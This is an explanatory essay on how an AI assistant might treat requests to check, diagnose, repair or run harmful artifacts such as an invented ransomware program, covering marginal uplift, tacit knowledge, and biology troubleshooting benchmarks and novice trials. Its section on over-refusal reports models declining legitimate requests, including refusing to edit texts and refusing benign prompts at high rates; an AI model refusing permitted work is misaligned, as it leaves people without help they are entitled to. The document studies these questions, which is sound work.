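# When an AI assistant is asked to check, test or debug something harmful

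## What does it mean to check, test or debug a harmful artifact?

People often ask an AI assistant to explain, test or find the faults in something it did not write, such as a program, a laboratory protocol, a plan or a letter. Most of this material is harmless, but some of it serves fraud, extortion or worse. Unlike a request to write such material, a request to check it starts from something harmful that already exists, so the difficulty is judging how much an answer would add. A ban on handling any harmful material would turn away the security staff and teachers who work with it for a living. But if the assistant allowed every request because checking is not creating, it could end up making a repair that turns a useless program into a damaging one.

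An *artifact* here is a program, protocol, plan or text that the user supplies and the assistant did not write. A *checking task* is any request to classify, explain, judge, test, diagnose or repair an artifact, rather than write a new one.

### Six requests about one program

Take an invented case. A user pastes a program into a chat. The program encrypts files that belong to other people, which means that it scrambles them so that nobody can open them without a digital key. Criminals use such programs, known as ransomware, to lock a company's files and then sell back the key. Below the program the user has pasted an error message, because the program stopped partway. The user does not explain where the program came from. Six requests could follow:

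1. Is this malicious?
2. What does it do?
3. Will it work?
4. Why does it fail?
5. Fix it.
6. Run it and report what happens.

Software testers already have words for most of this. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of an entry-level certificate in software testing, separates testing from debugging. Testing can mean running the software, which may make it fail (dynamic testing), or examining it without running it, which can find defects directly but cannot cause a failure (static testing). Debugging after a failure typically means reproducing the failure, finding the defect behind it, and fixing that defect. *Diagnosis* is therefore explaining why an artifact fails, and *repair* is supplying the change that makes it work. In the invented case, the user has already reproduced the failure and got the error message as a result.

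How much an answer helps depends on what the user lacked. Suppose the person who submitted the program could be either an extortionist who bought it or pieced it together and wants to use it, or an administrator who found it on a company server.

Confirming that a program is malicious gives an administrator who may not know it a reason to disconnect the server, but is no use to the extortionist, who already knows. Language models can distinguish malicious programs from harmless ones well. In *MalCVE* (2025), a model summarised code that other tools had reconstructed from 3,839 Java program files and judged whether each program was malicious, with a mean accuracy of 97 per cent.

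An explanation of what the program does is more useful to both the administrator and the extortionist. The administrator learns which files to worry about. The extortionist also learns something if he bought the program and cannot read it, so explanation carries some risk, but it doesn't fix a broken program. Models are capable of this task too. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two compact puzzle programs that human analysts had already worked through, and scored the written explanations on seven points of understanding. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did well enough on both programs to rule out a gap of more than one point behind the top human analysts. Neither the models nor the humans could run the programs, only read them.

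If the answer to "Will it work?" is no, an assistant that explains why has probably also answered "Why does it fail?", because the reason is usually a diagnosis. ISTQB makes the same point about static testing in general: a reader who finds a defect directly has no diagnosing left to do. A bare no would still save the extortionist a failed attempt and let the administrator know that the files may be intact, but few people would leave out the reason.

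That diagnosis can help victims. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) describes a coding mistake that the incident-response firm found in a live strain of ransomware. The mistake permanently ruins the files, so even the attackers cannot restore them and paying the ransom is pointless. A victim without backups needs to know that before sending money. The people who wrote the strain can also use the finding to fix their mistake.

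Repair gives the extortionist the working program he lacked. It gives the administrator very little, because she has no use for a better version of the program that attacked her. Improving criminals' software is sometimes legitimate, though. ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021) describes a victim who had paid a ransom and received a recovery tool so slow that he asked Michael Gillespie, a volunteer ransomware hunter, to speed it up. But that tool unlocks files, whereas the user in the invented case has pasted the program that locks them.

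Running the program reveals facts that reading it may miss. The administrator learns about an attack, while the extortionist learns whether a fix has solved the problem, a check that ISTQB calls confirmation testing. An assistant that can both repair and run the program can repeat those steps until it works, whether or not the user understands any of it. Running the program on a sealed test machine harms nobody, but on a connected machine the assistant would be carrying out the attack.

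The six requests run roughly from describing the artifact to acting on it, but this order doesn't rank them by danger. Running the extortionist's program unaltered on a sealed machine and reporting what it did may help him less than one accurate line of diagnosis. The danger depends on *marginal uplift*, which is how much the assistant raises a user's chance of success compared with the other help the user could get. This depends a good deal on how close the artifact already was to working.

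### How close diagnosis comes to repair

Two episodes in the ProPublica report suggest that there is little difference between explaining a fault and fixing it when the user is skilled.

In December 2020 Gillespie and another volunteer, Fabian Wosar, found a flaw in the ransomware of a gang named DarkSide that let them recover victims' files without payment. They quietly began looking for victims. On 11 January 2021 the antivirus company Bitdefender, which had found the flaw independently, announced a free recovery tool. The next day DarkSide thanked Bitdefender for the help and said it had fixed the flaw. Similarly, in 2014 Wosar had cleaned at least 350 computers of a strain called CryptoDefense, keeping his method secret, before the security company Symantec described the weakness in a blog post. Within 24 hours the attackers were spreading a corrected version, which went on to make $325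 million.

Neither gang needed to be given a repair. One only needed to know where the fault was, and DarkSide only needed to know that a fault existed and have a tool to take apart. Wosar told ProPublica that early ransomware developers often could not work out how others had broken their code unless someone pointed to the flaw, whereas later gangs employed people who could study a recovery tool and have the problem fixed in a day. If he is right, the work left between diagnosis and repair depends more on the user than on the answer, and for a beginner it may be most of the work.

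Bitdefender's director of threat research, Bogdan Botezatu, disputes this lesson. He replied that DarkSide might have spotted the problem anyway, that attackers pose as victims to find out about quiet recovery efforts, and that most real victims would never hear of an unadvertised tool. He may be right about the victims, but the two corrections came so quickly that they are hard to attribute to coincidence. Two episodes are too few to establish how often publishing a diagnosis prompts a correction.

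In the invented case, the user has an error message and knows that the program is broken. DarkSide's program, by contrast, locked files just as the gang wanted, and its weakness showed only to someone trying to undo the damage. A skilled attacker can usually track down the cause of an error message without help, but he may not know that a program which seems to work has a flaw. Answering a general "is anything wrong with this?" about a working program could therefore help him more than fixing a failing one.

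### The same requests as ordinary work

An assistant cannot identify bad users by the wording of a request to check, test or debug something harmful, because people in several occupations make such requests every day.

Malware analysts, who study malicious software, are the clearest case. *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues) defines malware analysis as finding out whether software is malicious and what it can do, which matches the first two requests almost word for word. For an earlier study, *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (2021), Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 professional analysts at 18 companies. The most common objective was to extract a sample's malicious behaviour. Other analysts grouped samples into families, wrote reports for clients or tracked attackers' methods. Most began by running the sample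 in a controlled setting or taking a limited look at the file. Some then read the code in depth so they could reconfigure the test system and run the sample again. An analyst at that stage has good reason to ask an assistant why a piece of malware will not run.

Biosafety committees do comparable work when they read a proposed laboratory project, judge whether it is safe to carry out and send back corrections. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2026) records that the committee approved one genomics project "with edits", asking the lead researcher to expand the summary and correct several entries. The US National Institutes of Health is revising the rules for such reviews, and its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page invited comments on a draft until 19 October 2026. According to the training provider CITI Program, committees would still review and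 approve research under the draft, but one member or a small group could clear some lower-risk work.

Content moderators mostly classify posts. *Trust & Safety Fundamentals*, a curriculum from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), defines content moderation as reviewing what users post against a platform's policies, by hand, by machine or both. A moderator who asks an assistant whether a post is a threat has to include the post, even if it is threatening.

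Teachers need harmful or harmful-looking examples that students can take apart. *REx86* (2025) reports a study in which 63 students from a university malware analysis course questioned an AI model about malware written for the study and rated how helpful the model had been. In the fictional scenario, a government had outlawed all references to small mammals, and the program framed whoever ran it by creating an account named "squirrellover" and opening a picture of a squirrel. Outside computing, Cornell Tech's *Teaching Trust and Safety* offers free course material on online harms and warns instructors to review the sensitive parts before assigning them.

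None of these jobs covers all six requests, and they match repair least well. The biosafety committee wanted a correct and complete registration, which is quite different from making an experiment succeed. Even so, an assistant can learn little about a person from a request to classify, explain, diagnose or run an artifact. The answers are *dual use*, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The assistant therefore has to decide whether to help based on other factors, such as the severity of the possible harm, the signs of purpose in the conversation or the size of the uplift, and AI companies' rules weigh these differently.

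### Things that work and texts that are read

The encrypting program, like a laboratory protocol or a plan of attack, harms people only if it works. Debugging matters so much for this group because a fault protects the people under threat, and fixing it removes that protection.

Propaganda and threats do their harm by being read. A misspelt threat still frightens, and a leaflet produces no error message to show that something is wrong with it. Merely looking at such material can also hurt the person checking it, whereas an analyst needs no protection from the sight of ransomware. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* page acknowledges that the company's human reviewers sometimes have to view graphic or disturbing content, and describes support to protect their health.

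Editing a text is the closest equivalent to repairing a program. Editing may make propaganda gradually more persuasive, whereas a repair can turn a program that fails into one that runs. Models sometimes refuse to edit harmful texts. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked several models to edit texts written by people, and the models refused those containing hate speech often enough that the researchers had to detect the refusals and exclude them from the analysis.

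Many tasks add even less to a text than editing does. *Transformation* means reworking text the user supplied, as in translating or summarising, without adding new harmful substance. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) calls the risk this carries *in-content harm*, because the harm lies in the supplied material while the task itself is ordinary. The paper argues that a professional human translator would refuse such material on ethical grounds. That seems too sweeping, since moderators and police need translations of threats written in languages they cannot read.

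The two groups overlap slightly. A fraudulent email is a text, but it is also meant to get a response, so its author can ask why nobody replies. Instructions for making a weapon are also a text, but they belong with the protocols because they cause harm when someone follows them successfully.

### Refusing, and refusing too much

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests in a test set that a model declines. Whether a high rate is good depends on the requests, since the rate should be high for a set of extortionists' requests and low for a set of administrators' requests. *Over-refusal* is declining a legitimate request.

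Published definitions of over-refusal differ in a way that matters for checking tasks. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the term for refusals of benign prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. *AOR-Bench* (2026) applies it more broadly, whenever a model withholds help although a safe and plausible answer is possible. Both give the example of a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The administrator's program, however, is actual ransomware, and only her purpose is benign. Refusing to help her would count as over-refusal under the *AOR-Bench* definition, but not under the one based on surface resemblance.

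Anyone counting refusals must also decide how to treat partial answers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) follows a common test, OR-Bench, and sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which decline the question but offer an alternative. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies that are refusals of either kind, excluding replies the judge could not score. On the test's hard set of harmless prompts, the starting model already refused 53 per cent, the paper's own safety training added 13 points, and a rival method refused 99 per cent. The paper therefore uses the starting model's rate as its baseline rather than zero. Under this scheme, if an assistant is asked to fix the encrypting program and offers only to explain it, the reply is an indirect refusal and raises the over-refusal rate as much as a direct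 one.

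## How much can a check or a fix add to something already written?

People who consider the extortionist and his broken program tend to make one of two arguments. One is that he already has the program, so helping with it adds little. The other is that a broken program is of little use to him, so the repair may provide most of its value.

The argument from possession also appears in debates about whole AI models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. OpenAI's rules for its models apply similar reasoning to material that users supply. This argument can mislead because a diagnosis or repair supplies something the user lacks. The CryptoDefense gang already had its program and still benefited from a published description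 of one flaw. The argument from the missing fix can also mislead, because it assumes that nobody else would provide the fix, when many error messages have an answer on the first page of a web search.

### Uplift as a difference between two chances

Both arguments are about the same quantity:

Marginal uplift = P(success with the assistant) − P(success with the next best help)

P means probability, and the next best help is whatever the user would otherwise have relied on, such as a search engine, another model, a friend or their own persistence.

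Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Nine steps each have a 0.9 chance of working, and one has a 0.1 chance. Multiplying the ten chances gives the plan about a 0.04 chance of success. An assistant that raises the weak step to 0.9 raises the plan's chance to about 0.35, an uplift of 0.31 if the user had no other help. If a forum post would have raised the weak step to 0.8 anyway, the baseline is about 0.31, and the same answer from the assistant adds only about 0.04.

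| Help the user gets | Chance that the invented plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04 |
| The assistant makes the nine strong steps certain but leaves the weak one | 0.10 |
| A forum post raises the weak step to 0.8 | 0.31 |
| The assistant raises the weak step to 0.9 | 0.35 |

The length of an answer is therefore a poor guide to its uplift. Perfecting the nine strong steps might take many pages and adds only 0.06 to the chance of success, while a one-line repair of the weak step can add five times as much. If the plan had a second step at 0.1, repairing one of the two weak steps would raise the chance from 0.004 to 0.04, and the user would still almost certainly fail.

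A check or fix adds little when the user could get similar help elsewhere, or when it goes to steps that were not holding the user back. It adds a lot when only one fault remains and the user has nobody else to ask. An assistant can often see the fault, but it can rarely see what other help the user has.

Uplift can also be negative, since a wrong diagnosis may lead the user to replace a part that worked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that bad advice from the models may explain some of the beginners' failures in one laboratory trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording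 mistakes and successes in each segment of a protocol. A single result at the end would not show whether the model had helped at the bottleneck.

### What counts as the next best help?

The best-known framework for such comparisons concerns open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their analysis has six steps:

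1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked. They also analysed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images altered without consent, because open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of specific people and plausible defences looked weak.

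The framework is about releasing a model, but most of it also applies to a single request. Its steps on defences are useful because a repaired program still has to get past antivirus software, and a victim with backups may have no reason to pay. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh added benefits against added risk, which is a serious gap for checking tasks because the same answer may help an administrator.

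Later work has concentrated on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several in use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Microsoft's safety framework considers uplift beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models, while Amazon's gives internet search as an example of an existing tool. An assistant that repairs the extortionist's program might add a lot compared with internet search and almost nothing compared with an open model that would make the same repair.

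According to Williams and colleagues, a substitute model cancels the added risk only if bad actors know about it, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They were writing about companies that relax their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, but the conditions also apply to a single answer. A better source of help makes no difference if the user has never heard of it. The baseline should therefore be what this user would probably have done otherwise, which may be much worse than the best help in existence.

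Another problem with using the latest rival model as the baseline is that each new model may look safe by comparison while the total risk becomes unacceptable, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns. In the invented plan, eight assistants released one after another could each raise the weak step by 0.1. Each would add only about 0.04 over its predecessor, but together they would add 0.31. A baseline without AI avoids this problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one, estimating the risk of several kinds of cyberattack first with no significant use of AI and then with every attacker using it fully. But such a comparison attributes to the newest assistant help that older ones already gave.

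Developers have not settled on an answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes their use of marginal risk as widespread and inconsistent. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. Most claims about how much or how little risk a model adds are therefore partly guesses about the risk that already exists without it.

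### What a bare "this will not work" is worth

An assistant can raise a user's chances of success without fixing anything. Suppose the extortionist has bought five programs, only one of which works, and needs a week to try each. If he tries them in random order, he will find the working one after three weeks on average. If an assistant correctly rules out the other four, he needs one week. If he can make only one attempt before someone notices him, the assistant's check raises his chance of success from 0.2 to 1. But if he has only one program and doesn't know how to fix it, correctly telling him that it doesn't work may persuade him to give up.

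How much such a verdict helps depends on the time and materials each attempt takes. If each attempt at a step has an independent 0.1 chance of working, 22 attempts give a 0.9 chance of at least one success. A patient user could try 22 variations of a short program in an afternoon, so the assistant would mostly save him time. If each attempt were a laboratory experiment lasting several weeks, 22 attempts would take more than a year, use up materials and give others more time to notice.

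### Skills that are hard to write down

A written answer can repair a weak step only if writing can convey what the user lacks. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. Scholars of weapons programmes have argued for decades about how much it matters, and the argument now extends to AI.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if their designers had no successors. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recall that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.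 They spent some of that time producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay doesn't measure tacit knowledge alone.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes an American case without that complication. The United States set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, but their first two tests failed. However, they were also trying unfamiliar materials and techniques, which would have made failure more likely anyway.

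The closest historical parallel to debugging a protocol is a Soviet anthrax weapon project that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Soviet institute sent extensive protocols and samples for the weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, but production there took five years. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the protocol to the site took three more years of experiments. The missing fix added a great deal to what the plant already had, but much of it could not have been conveyed in writing.

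Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI guidance can do much better. Troubleshooting advice is still written information, a beginner cannot tell when it is wrong, and even correct advice does not give him practical skill. Some knowledge is also spread across a team, so no single member has all of it.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that language models can put into words what success requires, so relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They also cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. But accurate guidance doesn't prove that a beginner could follow it, and chemistry may be easier than biology. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable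 knowledge* reports a suggestion, drawn from the failures of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones. The same article cites an argument against this distinction, which is that people need tacit knowledge even to use a bread machine that comes with a manual.

Part of the dispute comes from using one term, "tacit knowledge", for very different skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), rank these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose failures that no document covers takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills.

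This ordering suggests that an assistant's troubleshooting could add most when the fix depends on expert judgement that someone could write down but a beginner would struggle to find. Common failures have documented fixes, which the user may be able to find without the assistant. Help with undocumented failures is harder to find elsewhere, but a text-based assistant may lack the local facts it needs to diagnose them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting knowledge that people normally gain only by trying a protocol. Such a test covers only knowledge that someone has managed to write down, so a high score is not evidence that a model can pass on manual skill.

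Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but leads to more early failures, higher costs and delay. This position lies between the two camps and fits the history best, since the programmes behind the Soviet bomb and the anthrax weapon both succeeded in the end. The need for tacit knowledge also changes over time. Copying DNA by PCR once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Revill and Jefferson likewise link information technology to a partial erosion of tacit knowledge. If this is right, AI guidance could provide uplift by shortening the trial and error, even without replacing practical skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems in experiments, so the strongest doubts are about whether they help beginners.

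The need for tacit knowledge is less of a barrier with software than with laboratory work, because the assistant can write the corrected code and a computer can run it. The argument that a fix may supply the missing piece is therefore stronger for software, at least until the attacker has to break into a real network or negotiate a ransom.

### When the steps depend on one another

Real steps are rarely independent. Someone skilled enough to complete one step of a plan is more likely to complete the others. In the extreme case, the nine strong steps of the invented plan would succeed or fail together, with a 0.9 chance that all of them work. Repairing the weak step would then add 0.72 to the plan's chance of success instead of 0.31.

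Dependence between steps can also reduce uplift. If the repair lowered the chance of success at each of the other nine steps from 0.9 to 0.8, the plan's overall chance would reach only 0.12. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises assessments that look at one stage of weapons development in isolation, because contamination or rough handling at one stage can ruin the whole effort.

In principle, analysts can allow for dependence between steps by estimating each step's chance of success given that all the earlier ones succeeded. If the estimates are right, multiplying them gives the exact chance that every step succeeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how hard it is to get these estimates right. For one kind of attack on a computer network, the conditional chances multiplied to 0.084, while evidence about the complete attack gave 0.60. The paper uses the higher figure for its totals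 and leaves the sevenfold discrepancy as an open question.

A repair that changes only the weak step can raise a plan's chance of success by at most the chance that every other step works, whether or not the steps are independent. In the invented plan with independent steps, that limit is 0.39. Fixing one fault in a plan with several other serious faults therefore adds little, however good the repair.

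## What do biology studies show about help with troubleshooting?

Researchers have measured troubleshooting help most directly in biology, and their results seem to conflict. Language models now answer many written questions about failed experiments better than most specialists do, and beginners who use them do far better on such questions than beginners who can only search the web. But in the largest public laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the work than beginners without it.

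### Tests built around a mistake

Most troubleshooting tests start with a protocol that contains a deliberate error. In ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 collection of biology tests called LAB-Bench, each question presents a common published protocol with a serious error added, describes the result a scientist would get by following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. In the original version, a model only has to recognise the right fix among several options. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, OpenAI removed the options from 108 of the questions, so the model had to write the fix itself. As a human baseline, 19 scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory experience took the same test.

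A test like this needs one right answer, while a real protocol may have several things worth changing. For the successor, ProtocolQA2, experts chose errors that would unmistakably make the experiment fail, according to *LABBench2* (2026). Models are also instructed to name a single important error, because they otherwise tend to suggest several changes. Outside a test, a beginner would have to try those changes one by one.

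Other tests separate diagnosis from repair more clearly. BioLP-bench, as described in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), puts a critical mistake into a protocol and tests whether the model can find the step responsible. In *LabCompiler* (2026), the system gets a faulty protocol with no list of possible corrections and must repair the defects without changing the correct parts. The researchers planted some of those defects, but others are real mistakes from protocols that teams wrote for iGEM, a biology competition.

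OpenAI built its own test, TroubleshootingBench, from protocols that are not available online, so a model can't do well by remembering them. Scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics wrote out protocols they had used themselves, and changed at least several steps of any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each protocol, each with a subtle or realistic mistake and a description of the resulting failure. After independent review, the set had 52 protocols and 156 questions. Twelve other experts with doctorates provided the baseline.

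### Questions for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets a question right only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed on about one in 16 questions with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten.

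The experts' scores look low partly because of this strict marking. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited had a mean accuracy of 22.1 per cent. In the first results, from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

A model can pass this test without proposing a fix, since the test supplies the candidate statements. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) therefore classifies it as a test of knowledge, and ProtocolQA as a test of experimental design. Developers also use different versions of the test, so their scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI uses 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 and uses only the 107 that need no image.

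### Scores in 2026

OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting on GPT-6 Astra. Besides those already described, it used 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
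| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

In the last column, OpenAI counts questions that Astra declined to answer as correct, to get an upper limit on what the model could do. A model that refuses more therefore looks more capable. On the tacit-knowledge test, this rule turned 16 of the 60 answers from failures into successes. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training.

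Without adjustment, Astra beat the threshold on the virology test and on TroubleshootingBench. It fell short on ProtocolQA even with the adjustment. ProtocolQA uses the better-known protocols, so the model's success can't come mainly from remembering published procedures. The thresholds are rough, especially for TroubleshootingBench, where the baseline included 12 experts and one or two people near the top largely determine the threshold.

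SecureBio separately tested a pre-release version of Astra, which scored 57.8 per cent on the virology test, excluding questions it refused to answer. That was the highest score SecureBio had seen. But on a similar test about human pathogens, Astra scored 65.9 per cent, about the same as its predecessor's 66.5 per cent.

OpenAI treats Astra as having "High" biological capability, the level below "Critical" in its safety framework, because three of the four results exceeded their thresholds. It calls this a precaution and says further laboratory studies could change the conclusion. It is also considering retiring two of the tests, since models may be close to the highest scores those tests can usefully measure.

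### Beginners at a computer

A model's score doesn't measure how much the model would help a user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners who could use AI with beginners who could only search the web. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered questions from six written tests over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and design problems, each in only one condition. People in the AI condition could consult several leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

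Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tests, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy itself was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

The Virology Capabilities Test is the part of the study closest to pure troubleshooting. Beginners scored 27.7 per cent on it with AI and 5.1 per cent without. Beginners with AI also outscored experts without it, who averaged 22.2 per cent, but the beginners had more time. They had up to an hour and a half for a task, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes for a question.

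Models working alone often outscored beginners who were using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models scored 49.2 per cent, while beginners with AI scored 25.3 per cent. The beginners failed to use much of the models' ability in their submitted answers. This may be partly because they doubted correct advice from the models, since more deference to the models was associated with better results.

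Participants in the study chose error detection as AI's most useful function only 12 per cent of the time, well behind explaining concepts and finding information. Yet signs that major errors had been corrected were more common in the AI condition, by an estimated 37 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come more from error correction than from explanation. This is tentative, because the interval around the 37-point estimate runs from 6 to 67 points and a language model did the classifying. If it is right, people may underrate how much it helps to have their mistakes found.

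### The task on which AI made no clear difference

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight tests that showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. It is an expert-level design problem with six parts, and 15 participants worked on it for up to 13 hours. They averaged 58.2 per cent without AI and 53.4 per cent with it.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that they gave every participant the key published paper, so the task became interpreting a document instead of finding it. With that much help already available, AI could provide little marginal uplift. This is plausible, but with 15 people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

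A mistake in the instructions for human participants makes it harder to compare people with models on this task. The instructions left out one required piece of the answer to the sixth part, which accounted for 3 of the 10 marking criteria. The researchers therefore marked people on the other seven criteria but models on all ten. If the criteria counted equally, an answer that met only the seven shared criteria would score 100 per cent for a person and 70 per cent for a model.

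Refusals lowered the models' average further, because two of the four models declined most or all of the requests and each refusal scored zero. Beginners with AI outscored the average model on this task, but the marking and the refusals may be enough to explain that. The missing criteria don't affect the comparison between the two groups of beginners, because the researchers marked both on the same seven criteria.

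### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which participants had to carry out experiments, unlike those in the previous study. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, though half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI and the web, and 76 to have access to the web alone.

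Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

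The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a steep fall in the success rate or more than a doubling.

AI looked more useful for cell culture, or keeping living cells growing. In the AI group 68.8 per cent of people succeeded, against 55.3 per cent in the web group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts.

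Because the results were sparse, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

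The trial was too small because success rates were lower than planned. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the web group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The forecast in the trial paper was 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

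The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make complex laboratory work easy for beginners, but weak evidence that they made no difference. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants, too few to settle whether models help.

### How high scores and small laboratory gains can both be true

Some of the contrast comes from expressing the results as multiples. Without AI, beginners got 5.1 per cent on the virology test, so their score could rise many times over. In the laboratory, 55.3 per cent of the web group succeeded at cell culture, so that rate could have risen by a factor of 1.8 at most. The gains are closer in percentage points, at 22.6 on the virology test and 13.5 in cell culture.

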